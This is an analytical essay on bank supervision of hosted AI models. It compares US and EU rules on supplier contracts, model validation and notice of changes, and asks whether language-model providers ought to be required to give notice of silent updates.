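On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), that gives its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the framework applies to ordinary chatbots and document readers. The OCC notes that the framework is most relevant to generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 covers other kinds.

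The framework has 16 components, from permitted use to internal audit, and none of them is a requirement. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises, and the agency expects to revise it regularly.

Examiners should look harder at uses where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a basic rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, a bank's payslip reader deserves more attention than its complaint summariser, even if both run on the same model snapshot.

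On validation, the OCC partly reverses the effect of the footnote. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative AI. A bank may adapt how widely, how often and how independently it tests a system, depending on factors such as how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary, and whether the model comes from a supplier or is continuously updated. A bank could use this to justify testing a frequently updated model every week, or to argue that full validation is pointless because the model will soon change again. For the payslip reader, weekly tests seem better, since a small sample of payslips takes little work to check.

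Several other components of the framework depend on the bank knowing about changes. After a material change, a bank may reassess the risk of a use and update its record of what the system is for. It may also review privacy when the model or provider changes, and report significant changes to its managers. But if the provider edits a hidden instruction without announcing it, nobody at the bank knows there is anything to reassess. The OCC wrote the framework for examiners, so the framework doesn't require providers to tell their customers about changes.

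The framework groups supplier risk with testing, documentation, auditability and internal audit, under evidence that a bank's controls work. For a hosted model, the provider holds much of that evidence, including its deployment logs. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. This is fair about the bank's own conduct, since an examiner can read its test results, sample its loan files and ask who approved the prompt. But to learn what the provider changed, the examiner would have to use the agencies' separate power to examine suppliers, or rely on what the contract lets the bank find out.

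### What the contract should contain

The current US guidance on suppliers dates from June 2023. According to regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023), it covers the stages of a relationship from planning, due diligence (investigating a supplier before signing) and contract negotiation to monitoring and termination. The full text, the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), also lists subjects for a bank to consider in its contracts, including performance measures, a right to audit and the use of subcontractors.

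Bowman, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, voted against the 2023 guidance. She objected that it lacked the practical aids and tools that had come with earlier guidance and mattered most to small banks. The Federal Reserve is now consulting on a separate guide for the community banks it supervises.

On September 11, 2026, the bank agencies and the credit union regulator proposed to replace the 2023 guidance, which they consider "overly detailed". Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the proposal omits the lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers. It has four general components: identifying risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors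 make up for information a supplier won't share. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and the bank would no longer be expected to keep a list of all its suppliers. Comments are now due December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

The proposal defines a higher-risk relationship as one whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material harm to the bank's finances. This definition suits a payments processor that goes offline better than a hosted model, whose worst faults may occur while the service is running normally. If an unannounced change makes a model misread 3% of payslips, the bank still gets an answer to every request, and an examiner might reasonably wonder whether anything has been disrupted. Another part of the proposal would have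 banks consider the size and likelihood of potential harm, which would cover this case more naturally.

DORA, the EU act that provides for oversight of critical suppliers, also sets binding rules on banks' contracts for ongoing technology services, which almost certainly include hosted models. Article 28 makes the bank fully responsible for its own compliance and requires it to keep a register of its technology contracts. Article 29 requires it to consider, before signing, how hard the supplier would be to replace. Article 30 sets out what the contract must contain.

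The strictest terms apply to services that support a "critical or important" function, broadly one whose failure would materially damage the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with its licence conditions. Reading payslips would probably qualify at a bank that mostly makes consumer loans, but summarising complaints probably wouldn't, so a shorter list of terms would apply to it. The table compares the strictest terms with the list in the 2023 US guidance.

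| Subject | 2023 US guidance: terms a bank should consider | DORA: terms a bank must obtain for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Measures or benchmarks | Precise targets, with corrective action if the supplier misses them |
| Access and audit | A right to audit and to require fixes | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the bank, its chosen auditor and its supervisor |
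| Notice | Notice of significant strategic or operational changes | Notice of anything that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet the agreed service levels |
| Exit | Terms for termination and an orderly handover | Termination rights and a compulsory transition period; the bank must also have a tested exit plan |

If an inspection under the audit right would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance instead. For a hosted model, this may often be something like a SOC 2 report.

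DORA ties the duty of notice to the agreed service levels, so the contract determines which changes the provider must report. If the only service level is that the endpoint responds to 99.9% of requests, the provider could replace the model with a worse one and owe the bank no notice under this clause. If the contract also requires 99% accuracy on an agreed set of payslips, the provider must report a change that threatens that figure. Few providers would promise accuracy on a task they don't control, but they might agree to report changes to the weights, precision or hidden instructions.

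The exit terms have a similar gap. They protect a bank that is losing its supplier, but a customer of a hosted model more often loses a particular snapshot of it. Anthropic can retire a snapshot on 60 days' notice while the contract continues, and the bank may need longer than that to validate its replacement. A careful bank would negotiate to keep each snapshot available for longer.

DORA's contract rules bind banks and don't require suppliers to offer the terms. But a supplier that wants European banks as customers has a strong reason to accept the terms, because the banks can't lawfully buy without them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have prepared standard DORA terms for their cloud services. A European bank that uses Claude through Amazon would get its audit rights from Amazon, and those rights might not cover Anthropic's decisions about the model.

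### What banks obtain in practice

The best recent account of what US banks can get from suppliers is the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (May 2026). The association, a trade group for retail banks, wrote it with three other industry groups after a roundtable that included JPMorgan Chase, Capital One, Anthropic, and current and former regulators. The participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them.

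Their main complaint was that banks often lack the bargaining power to get information, audit rights or contractual protection from the largest cloud and AI companies. A bank may be unable to get test results, performance data or an account of how the supplier developed its product. Small and medium-sized banks have the most trouble. Some newer suppliers are willing to help but don't know what banks have to ask for, so negotiations with them can also be slow.

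The report contains no figures on how many banks asked for a given term and how many got it. It was also written by people with an interest in the matter, who want regulators to stop criticising banks for failing to obtain information that suppliers won't sell. But regulators have noticed the same problem with core providers, the companies that run a bank's main account systems, and it long predates language models. In November 2025 the OCC (2025) asked for evidence about small banks' difficulties with essential suppliers, especially core providers. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that regulators have since said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence.

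The association goes further about AI, arguing that banks can't credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere because alternatives often don't exist. This seems overstated for hosted models. At least three large American companies sell them, and a bank can run an open-weight model on its own hardware. To switch, a bank has to rewrite its prompts and repeat its validation. A bank with thousands of engineers can do that work and use the threat of leaving in negotiations, but one with two people in its technology department mostly can't.

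Some banks told the roundtable that the detail of the 2023 guidance helped them because, when a supplier resisted a request, they could point to the passage that recommended it. They worried that they would lose this support if the text became shorter and more general, and one participant cited the exclusion of generative AI from SR 26-2 as an example of a damaging change. Four months later, the agencies proposed to remove the detailed lists.

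However, listing a term in non-binding guidance gives a bank leverage only if the supplier believes that the bank will suffer without it. The bank can argue that its examiner will object, but SR 26-2 and the proposal on suppliers both make an objection less likely by promising that departures from guidance won't in themselves lead to supervisory action. The association's request that examiners excuse banks for missing information would weaken the argument further, because a bank can't easily tell a provider that it must have a change log while telling its examiner that it was fine to go without one.

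More promisingly, the association wants the agencies to deal directly with a critical supplier on behalf of all banks when the supplier's refusal to cooperate prevents a bank from controlling a risk. It also encourages regulators to raise model risk when they examine companies that serve banks. One regulator asking OpenAI for its deployment logs would have far more influence than a hundred small banks asking separately.

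Banks could also pool their efforts. The agencies' proposal accepts that a bank may rely on a consortium or a standards body, such as the FDIC's planned BISDO. Clark Hill lists the Consumer Bankers Association among the trade groups working on that plan.

Much of the debate about documentation fails to distinguish information that nobody has from information that the provider has but the bank lacks. The association points out that an AI supplier acting in good faith may be unable to provide everything that traditional due diligence calls for. For example, nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model reads one payslip correctly and another wrongly. But a provider can easily know when it changed the weights, the precision or a hidden instruction, because its own staff made the change. Examiners can sensibly stop asking for explanations that don't exist and still expect banks to seek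 a dated list of changes.

Without help from the provider, a bank can at least limit the damage. The association recommends "circuit breakers", controls that detect a failure, isolate the faulty system and switch to a backup. For the payslip reader, an employee could check 200 payslips a week by hand, and the bank could return to manual reading if the model had misread more than four. If the model normally misreads 1%, the chance of a false alarm in any week is about 5%. If an unannounced change raised the error rate to 4%, the bank would catch it in the first week about 90% of the time, but would still have to recheck the applications it had processed that week.

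### Whether leaving out generative AI helps or harms

There are reasonable arguments for excluding generative AI. An examiner who applied SR 11-7 literally could have asked for a full account of a language model's design and training data, which no bank could supply. Participants at the roundtable complained that some examiners already treat flexible guidance as a checklist and ask for documents that don't exist. Banks might have responded by avoiding useful tools. The OCC believes AI can help banks detect fraud, serve customers faster and lower their costs. Detailed guidance would also have gone out of date quickly, so a framework the OCC can revise every few months suits the technology better than a document that stood for fifteen years.

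FINOS, an industry group for open-source software in finance, points out that laws on fair lending and on notices to rejected applicants still apply despite the exclusion, as do state laws. A bank that uses a language model to help make loan decisions has as many legal duties as before, but FINOS argues that it no longer has a single framework within which to defend the model.

Critics think this loss matters. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI, because safety and soundness still require an answer. Banks would then have to guess which answers are good enough. If so, the exclusion could also discourage adoption, since a cautious bank may avoid a tool when it doesn't know what its examiner will accept. The OCC has eased this problem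 for the banks it supervises, but its framework only offers suggestions.

The consulting firm Protiviti (2026) sees shortcomings in both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance, because the risks of generative and agentic AI extend beyond traditional model risk. For example, an agent that can send payments needs limits on its permissions, which statistical validation cannot provide. This is a good reason to supplement model risk management rather than stop applying it.

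On balance, the critics have the better case where the use is important, as in lending. Of the three parts of validation, only conceptual soundness is hard to apply to a hosted model, and SR 26-2 already accepts comparison with other models as a substitute. The other two, outcomes analysis and monitoring, work well, as the payslip example shows. The agencies didn't need the exclusion to protect harmless uses. SR 26-2 lets a bank do very little for a model that it judges immaterial, so the guidance could have covered a tool that drafts internal memos with almost no extra work for the bank. The agencies would have had to widen their definition of a model beyond quantitative estimates, but that seems a smaller problem than having no common standard for generative AI.

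The practical difference is greatest when a model changes. SR 11-7 called for new validation after a material change, and a bank could show its supplier that passage. US banks now have no joint guidance on when to validate a hosted model again after learning that it has changed. At most, an examiner may ask what the bank did, if the OCC supervises it.

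## How financial rules handle notice of change

A bank can't retest a hosted model after a change it doesn't know about. In other situations, financial rules require companies to give notice of change. A bank has to warn cardholders before it raises a fee, so that they have time to leave. It has to consult its supervisor before it rewrites some of the models that set its capital, so that the supervisor has time to object. It has to report a serious computer failure within hours, so that the people affected can limit the damage. These purposes largely explain how long each notice period is and which changes the rules don't cover.

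### Notice that lets a customer leave

A US bank that wants to raise a credit card's annual fee from $50 to $95 on March 1 must write to the affected cardholders by January 15. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit disclosures, requires at least 45 days' notice, a period Congress set in the Credit Card Act of 2009. According to eCFR's *§ 1026.9 Subsequent disclosure requirements*, the bank must summarise the new terms in a table and state when they take effect.

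A cardholder can reject the new fee before that date. The bank then can't charge it, treat the account as in default because of the rejection, or impose a harsher repayment method than the regulation allows. But it can stop the cardholder from borrowing more on the card, so in practice the right to reject only lets the cardholder leave on the old terms.

The 45-day period applies only to "significant" changes, which the regulation lists. They include changes to the main terms that the bank had to disclose when it opened the account, and any increase in the minimum payment, so nobody has to judge whether a change matters to a particular cardholder. The bank can't shorten the period by reserving a general right to change its terms. Under the eCFR text, a cardholder doesn't agree to a particular change by accepting such a clause or by continuing to use the card.

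Cardholders can't reject a higher interest rate in this way. The bank must instead give up to four principal reasons for the increase, in order of importance, and say which balances will keep the old rate. Another part of Regulation Z generally protects existing balances, so a cardholder can mostly avoid the new rate by not using the card.

The table compares this rule with three others. The details for deposit accounts come from the CFPB's *§ 1030.5 Subsequent disclosures*, and those for electronic transfers come from the eCFR's *§ 1005.8 Change in terms notice; error resolution notice*. The EU column describes the second payment services directive, adopted in 2015.

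| | Credit cards (Regulation Z) | Deposit accounts (Regulation DD) | Electronic transfers (Regulation E) | EU payment contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 45 days | 30 days | 21 days | Two months |
| Trigger | A significant change, as the rule defines it | A change that may lower the yield or otherwise hurt the customer | Higher fees, more liability, fewer kinds of transfer or stricter limits | A change to the contract |
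| Main exceptions | Lower charges, longer grace periods, the announced end of a promotional rate | Variable interest rates, the price of printed cheques, deposits of a month or less | Urgent changes for security | Better rates for the customer, and rates that follow an agreed reference rate |
| Special right | To reject many changes other than rate increases | None | None | To reject the change and end the contract free of charge |

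Most of the exceptions follow from the purpose of advance notice. A lower fee gives customers no reason to leave, and a promotional rate that ends on the announced date doesn't surprise them. The security exception instead exists because a bank closing a weakness in its transfer system can't wait 21 days. If a security change becomes permanent, the bank must tell customers within 30 days or with their next statement, unless the explanation would endanger security.

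Other exceptions also allow large changes without advance notice. Most US savings accounts have variable rates, so Regulation DD lets a bank cut the rate from 4% to 3% without notifying the customer in advance. On $20,000 of savings, that cut costs the customer about $200 a year, far more than the $45 increase in the card fee. Regulation Z likewise requires no advance notice when a bank suspends a customer's credit or closes the account, which are among the changes that affect a cardholder most.

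The EU directive covers more changes than the US rules, but the contract can treat silence as consent, so that a customer who ignores the notice for two months is bound by the new terms. The US rules don't require active consent either. However, a US bank that announces a change by sending revised deposit terms must highlight what is different, so customers don't have to compare two long documents.

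### Notice that lets a supervisor object

Some large banks use their own models to estimate the risk weights in their capital ratios. Such a bank could change a model to lower the weights, and therefore the capital it needs, without making its loans any safer. EU law therefore requires the bank to get its supervisor's permission for material changes to these models and to notify the supervisor of any other changes.

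The dividing lines are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), a binding technical standard. Let $T$ be the bank's total risk-weighted exposures, meaning its loans and similar claims after weighting for credit risk. Let $R_0$ be the part that the model covers before the change, and $R_1$ the same part afterwards. The bank calculates two ratios:

$$a = \frac{R_0 - R_1}{T} \qquad\qquad m = \frac{R_0 - R_1}{R_0}$$

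The first is the fall as a share of the bank's total, and the second is the fall as a share of the amount the model covers. The bank must use the same loans on the same date for both versions of the model, so that growth in its lending doesn't affect the result.

| What the bank must do | Numerical test | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval | $a \ge 1.5\%$ or $m \ge 15\%$ | The change is on a list of changes that always need approval |
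| Notify at least two months before the change | $m \ge 5\%$ | The change is on a second list |
| Notify afterwards, at least once a year | None | Any other change |

Take a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, of which a mortgage model covers €20 billion. A new version of the model would reduce the €20 billion to €18.6 billion:

$$a = \frac{1.4}{100} = 1.4\% \qquad\qquad m = \frac{1.4}{20} = 7\%$$

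Both ratios are below the approval thresholds, but 7% is above the 5% threshold for notice, so the bank must give two months' notice unless the change is on the approval list. If the bank holds capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted exposures, the new version would free €140 million of capital. A slightly larger reduction, to €18.4 billion, would bring $a$ to 1.6%, and the bank would need approval.

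For a model that covers more than a tenth of the bank's exposures, the 1.5% approval test is stricter than the 15% test, because 15% of 10% is 1.5%. For smaller models, the 15% test is stricter. A model covering €2 billion would need approval for a fall of €300 million, even if that is only 0.3% of the bank's total.

The supervisor has two months to oppose a change by reclassifying it as material, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA) in *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). If the supervisor does nothing in that time, the bank can go ahead.

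All these tests count only decreases. If a new version raised the mortgages' risk-weighted exposures by 30%, the bank could report it afterwards unless the change was on one of the lists. The supervisor wants to prevent the bank from holding too little capital, and the rule doesn't protect a borrower who gets a worse rating. The tests would also miss a new version that rated half the borrowers safer and the other half riskier, leaving the total unchanged. The lists are meant to catch changes like this, and the EBA describes the thresholds as a backstop to the lists.

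The regulation also makes it harder to avoid the tests. A bank can't split one material change into several small ones, and if it is unsure which category applies, it must choose the strictest. An application for approval must include the reason for the change, the date it will take effect, a report from the bank's independent validators, and the model's current and previous version numbers. A bank that only gives notice doesn't have to send the validation report or the version numbers.

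### Fewer approvals in the EU

In March 2026 the EBA proposed requiring approval for fewer model changes. Banks had been sending supervisors so many applications that supervisors had little time for their own investigations, and banks waited too long to start using better models. The draft keeps the thresholds of 1.5%, 15% and 5% but shortens the list of changes that always need approval. It also relies on new minimum values in the final Basel standards, which limit how far a bank's own models can lower its required capital.

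A complete redesign would still need approval whatever its effect on capital. For example, a bank would have to apply before replacing a simple regression with a neural network, because neural networks are harder to interpret and challenge. Some changes to how the bank defines default would also still need approval. Adding a new risk factor to a model, such as the borrower's length of employment, would usually need only two months' notice, unless it fundamentally changed how the model ranked borrowers. The bank would decide how large a change in ranking counts as fundamental.

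The draft applies the same reasoning to the tests a bank's validators use. If the bank drops a test without replacing it or lowers the pass mark, it has to notify the supervisor in advance. If it only makes its tests stricter, it can report that later. This is a sensible way to save supervisors' time, since a bank is unlikely to be hiding a problem by making its tests harder to pass.

The draft is less convincing on changes that affect several models, because it would compare each model separately with the 1.5% threshold. Suppose the bank has five models, each covering €15 billion, and one new method lowers each figure by €1.2 billion. For each model, $a$ is 1.2% and $m$ is 8%, so two months' notice is enough unless the change is on the approval list. Yet the bank's total would fall by €6 billion, or 6%, four times the threshold. The supervisor could still object during the notice period,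 but only if it spotted the combined effect in time.

The draft revision cannot apply until the European Commission adopts it. In June 2026 the EBA's status page, *Regulatory Technical Standards*, still listed it as "Not yet applicable", and there is no clear sign that the Commission has adopted it since. The 2014 regulation, as amended in 2015, therefore still applies to credit models. Separate EU rules for models of trading losses require banks to get approval for material changes and give four weeks' notice of other changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025).

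### The American counterpart

US law is much less precise. CustomsMobile's *§ 217.123*, a copy of the federal regulation, requires a bank that uses its own models to calculate capital requirements to notify the Federal Reserve of any change that would materially alter its risk-weighted assets for a type of exposure, such as retail loans, and of any significant change to its modelling assumptions. Unlike the EU's thresholds, it covers increases in risk-weighted assets as well as decreases, but it doesn't put a number on "material".

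The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Relating to Notifications of Material Changes to Advanced Systems* (2014), which the OCC helped to write, let each bank set its own test of which changes were material. It asked banks for notice at least 30 days before the start of the quarter in which a change would take effect, and encouraged them to contact supervisors well before that deadline. Supervisors would try to give preliminary feedback within 90 to 120 days, and might recommend that the bank wait. A bank that gave notice on June 1 could therefore start using a new model on July 1 and receive that feedback between August 30 and September 29.

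The guidance deals with small changes that add up over time better than a single threshold does. It asked each bank to send its supervisors a history of how recent model changes had affected its risk-weighted assets, and to keep an inventory of past and planned changes. Suppose a bank makes four changes in four years and each lowers the figure by 4%. Together they lower it by

$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 15\%,$$

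although no single change looks very large. The guidance isn't binding, and it refers banks to SR 11-7, which no longer applies.

The American duty may soon apply to very little. In March 2026 the three bank agencies proposed using standard formulas instead of banks' own models to set capital requirements for credit risk, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Banks could still use their own models for trading losses (OCC, 2026, *Bulletin 2026-9*). The Congressional Research Service expects the plan to lower capital requirements overall (*Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*). The rules were not yet final on December 1, when Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt them that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

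If the final rule follows the proposal, US supervisors will no longer need notice for capital purposes when a bank rewrites a credit model, because the model won't affect the bank's capital requirement. A standard formula also avoids the problem of a model that outsiders can't easily check, though it may measure a particular bank's risks less accurately.

### Periodic reports from exchanges

Stock exchanges and clearing houses often change their software, and a mistake can stop a market. The SEC's Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), adopted in 2014, requires them and some large private trading venues to report material changes to their systems every quarter. The report is due within 30 days after the quarter ends and covers material changes completed, under way or planned in the past, current and next quarters. Each institution writes its own reasonable criteria for what is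 material.

The SEC may therefore learn of a change long before it happens or some time afterwards. A report due on April 30 covers January to September, so it should include an upgrade that an exchange has planned for September. But if the exchange decides on a change in May and completes it in June, the SEC may first learn of it from the report due on July 30. The SEC originally proposed 30 days' advance notice of every material change. Exchanges objected to the burden and the delay, and the SEC settled for quarterly reports.

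These reports help SEC staff decide what to examine, and let them ask why an exchange plans to replace two important systems in the same month, but they don't give the SEC a chance to approve each change. A stricter rule applies to payment and settlement systems that US authorities have designated as systemically important. Their operators must give 60 days' notice of changes that could materially affect risk, and the supervisor can object. If an operator later amends its plan, the Federal Reserve's *Material Change Submission Instructions* ask for the reasons and for the effect on risks to participants and the wider financial system.

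Notice of a planned change is little protection against a mistake in carrying it out. In late July 2012 the broker-dealer Knight Capital began installing new trading software on its eight servers, in stages, and missed one of them. On August 1 old code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A quarterly report would have described the intended upgrade correctly. (Regulation SCI doesn't cover broker-dealers like Knight, and in June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal to extend it to the largest ones.)

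### Notice that lets others limit the damage

The 2021 rule *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers*, issued by the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, gives a bank 36 hours to notify its main federal regulator of a serious incident. Broadly, an incident counts as serious if it has materially disrupted the bank's operations or its services to many customers, or is reasonably likely to. The agencies gave a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages as an example, so an incident doesn't have to be an attack.

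The 36 hours begin when the bank determines that such an incident has happened. If a system fails on Monday morning and the bank reaches that conclusion at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, it has until 5 a.m. on Thursday. A phone call or an email is enough, because the agencies want an early warning more than a full explanation. They can then help the bank and check whether other banks have the same problem.

A bank's technology suppliers have a separate duty. A supplier must tell each affected bank "as soon as possible" once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted its service for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. The rule sets no deadline in hours, and it exempts maintenance, tests and software updates that the supplier had already told the bank about. Each bank then notifies its regulator, so a regulator may hear about one failure at a large supplier from hundreds of banks.

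In the EU, DORA asks for more detail in three stages.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification |
| Final report | One month after the intermediate report, or after its latest update |

If a bank notices a failure at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies it as major at 3 p.m., it must notify its supervisor by 7 p.m. that day. If it sends the notification at 7 p.m., the intermediate report is due by 7 p.m. on Thursday. The staged deadlines let the bank warn its supervisor before it knows the cause, but require it to explain the cause later.

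An incident is generally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of several thresholds. These include affecting more than 10% of the service's clients (or more than 100,000 clients) and costing more than €100,000. The bank must also tell its clients without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests. The American rule has no such requirement, although other US laws require notice when someone steals personal data.

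These rules measure materiality by harm to services, money or data, whereas the EU's rule on capital models measures it by a fall in risk-weighted exposures. A failed update could, for example, halt payments for a day without changing the bank's capital requirement.

### Whether people read notices

A notice gives customers a chance to leave only if they read it, and most people don't read terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it. They concluded that careful readers were far too few to support some economists' hope that sellers would keep terms fair for everyone to avoid losing them.

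The evidence from banking is also discouraging, although a letter about a change may get more attention than a licence agreement because it is shorter and concerns an account the customer already has. *Message received?* (Hunt, Kelly and Garavito, 2015), a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found that annual summaries of account charges had no effect on how much customers paid in overdraft charges or on whether they switched banks. A text that arrives when the balance is low gives the customer a chance to act that day, and customers who signed up for both text alerts and a mobile banking app reduced their unarranged overdraft charges by an estimated 24%.

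Customers often don't switch accounts even when they receive a well-designed notice. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure*, Adams, Hunt and colleagues (2021) ran trials with about 124,000 savers at five UK institutions, telling some of them about accounts that paid more. The design of the notice made a difference, but most savers kept their existing accounts. Some may have had good reasons, such as a small balance, but many gave up interest they could have earned with a few minutes' work.

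The American credit card law allows a rough comparison between disclosing costs and limiting them. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, estimated that its limits on fees saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year. The law also made banks print on statements the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years, but the share of cardholders who paid that amount rose by only about half a percentage point. The study didn't test the 45-day notice, but it suggests that limiting what banks may charge protects cardholders much more than informing them does.

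Notices after an incident seem to do somewhat better. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they required companies to report stolen data. The laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. Some people who received a notice presumably cancelled a card or watched their accounts more closely. Companies may also have improved their security to avoid having to send notices, which would have helped even people who ignored them.

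## Which notice rules could apply to language model services

Notices seem to help most when the people who receive them can act on them. A company that builds on a hosted model usually can. It can rerun its tests, return to manual work for a week or switch to another model. The argument for a duty to warn such companies is short:

1. Customers rely on a model's behaviour staying the same.
2. They can't detect changes cheaply.
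3. Providers know about changes, because they make them.
4. Providers should therefore give notice.

It doesn't quite follow that the law should require notice. Even if customers depend on stability and only providers can see the changes, a legal duty would add little if customers could already get notice by contract. The premises are also true of only some customers and some changes.

### Who relies on stability, and who can see a change

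*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) studied how long a test result stays true. Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. The study used 248,400 requests in three rounds over 13 months. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round. But one GPT-4.1 snapshot, still available under the same name a year later, showed only about four-fifths as much bias as before. An investment fund that relied on the first result would still have known the direction of the bias, but not its size. Facchini can't tell what caused the change, and ran too few repeats to rule out ordinary variation.

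A customer that needs only a broad fact about a model depends less on the exact version, but other customers need a result to hold for a fixed period. For example, New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit, which counts as evidence for up to a year. None of the providers Facchini examined promises a year's notice before retiring a model.

Some customers prefer the newest model to a stable one, so they use an alias. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, treats this as a fault because a program's behaviour can change even when nobody has edited its code. A customer that chooses an alias has a weaker claim to a long warning, but would still benefit from knowing the date of each change.

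Some tests for changes in a model cost customers only cents a year if the provider returns token probabilities. But measuring a small fall in quality on the customer's own task can take thousands of graded answers, and outside tests rarely identify the cause. Customers could share the cost by paying a specialist to monitor many models, but the providers' terms may hinder this. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine providers either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language broad enough to cover it. The paper proposes legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, but it suggests non-commercial intent as a condition, so a paid monitoring service might not qualify.

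Providers know when they deliberately change a model or its instructions, but they don't always know about accidental changes, as Anthropic's misrouting of requests in August 2025 showed. They also can't predict how a change will affect thousands of different products. A sensible rule would require providers to report what they changed and when, and leave each customer to measure the effect on its own task.

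### Whether customers could simply contract for notice

A large bank has the lawyers and money to negotiate for notice. If notice is worth more to the bank than it costs the provider, the two should be able to agree on a price. A law requiring notice might then do nothing except make other customers pay for notices they don't need.

The public evidence suggests that ordinary customers don't get such terms. Facchini read the terms and documentation of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retirement in its documentation, not its commercial terms, so it can change the promise by editing a web page. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. Negotiated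 contracts may be better, but outsiders can't read them. US banks have complained that they lack the bargaining power to get information from the largest AI companies, and most customers have less bargaining power than a bank.

Even with equal bargaining power, customers might not get a worthwhile change notice, because its value is spread among them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a notice costs a provider $5,000 to prepare and is worth $50 to each of 1,000 customers. The notice is worth $50,000 in total, but no single customer would pay $5,000 for it. An unannounced change can also harm people outside the contract who had no chance to negotiate, such as a loan applicant whose payslip the model misreads.

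The objection is much stronger for expensive promises that customers can reasonably negotiate and pay for, such as guaranteed accuracy on one customer's task or several extra years of access to a snapshot. The law could instead require dated notice of deliberate changes by default, which is cheap to provide, and let business customers waive it for a lower price. A lender shouldn't be able to waive it for a model used in credit decisions, because applicants would bear some of the harm.

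### What AI law already counts as a new or modified model

A provider might urgently fix a safety filter, reduce a model's numerical precision, edit a hidden instruction, or point an alias to a new snapshot. Several AI laws attach duties to new or modified models, but they would not cover most of these changes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the European Commission's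 *General FAQ* explains:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the original training took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the modification would need more than $10^{25}$. That is a hundred times the Commission's rough minimum of $10^{23}$ operations for a general-purpose model.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which institutions quickly changed what an open-weight model could do by fine-tuning it on fairly small data sets, using far less than a third of the original training compute. Filters, lower numerical precision and hidden instructions can also change behaviour, and may need no training.

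The AI Act also requires providers to keep their documentation up to date and give it to companies that build on the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes. But the documentation doesn't have to cover precision or hidden instructions, so that duty wouldn't apply to a change in either.

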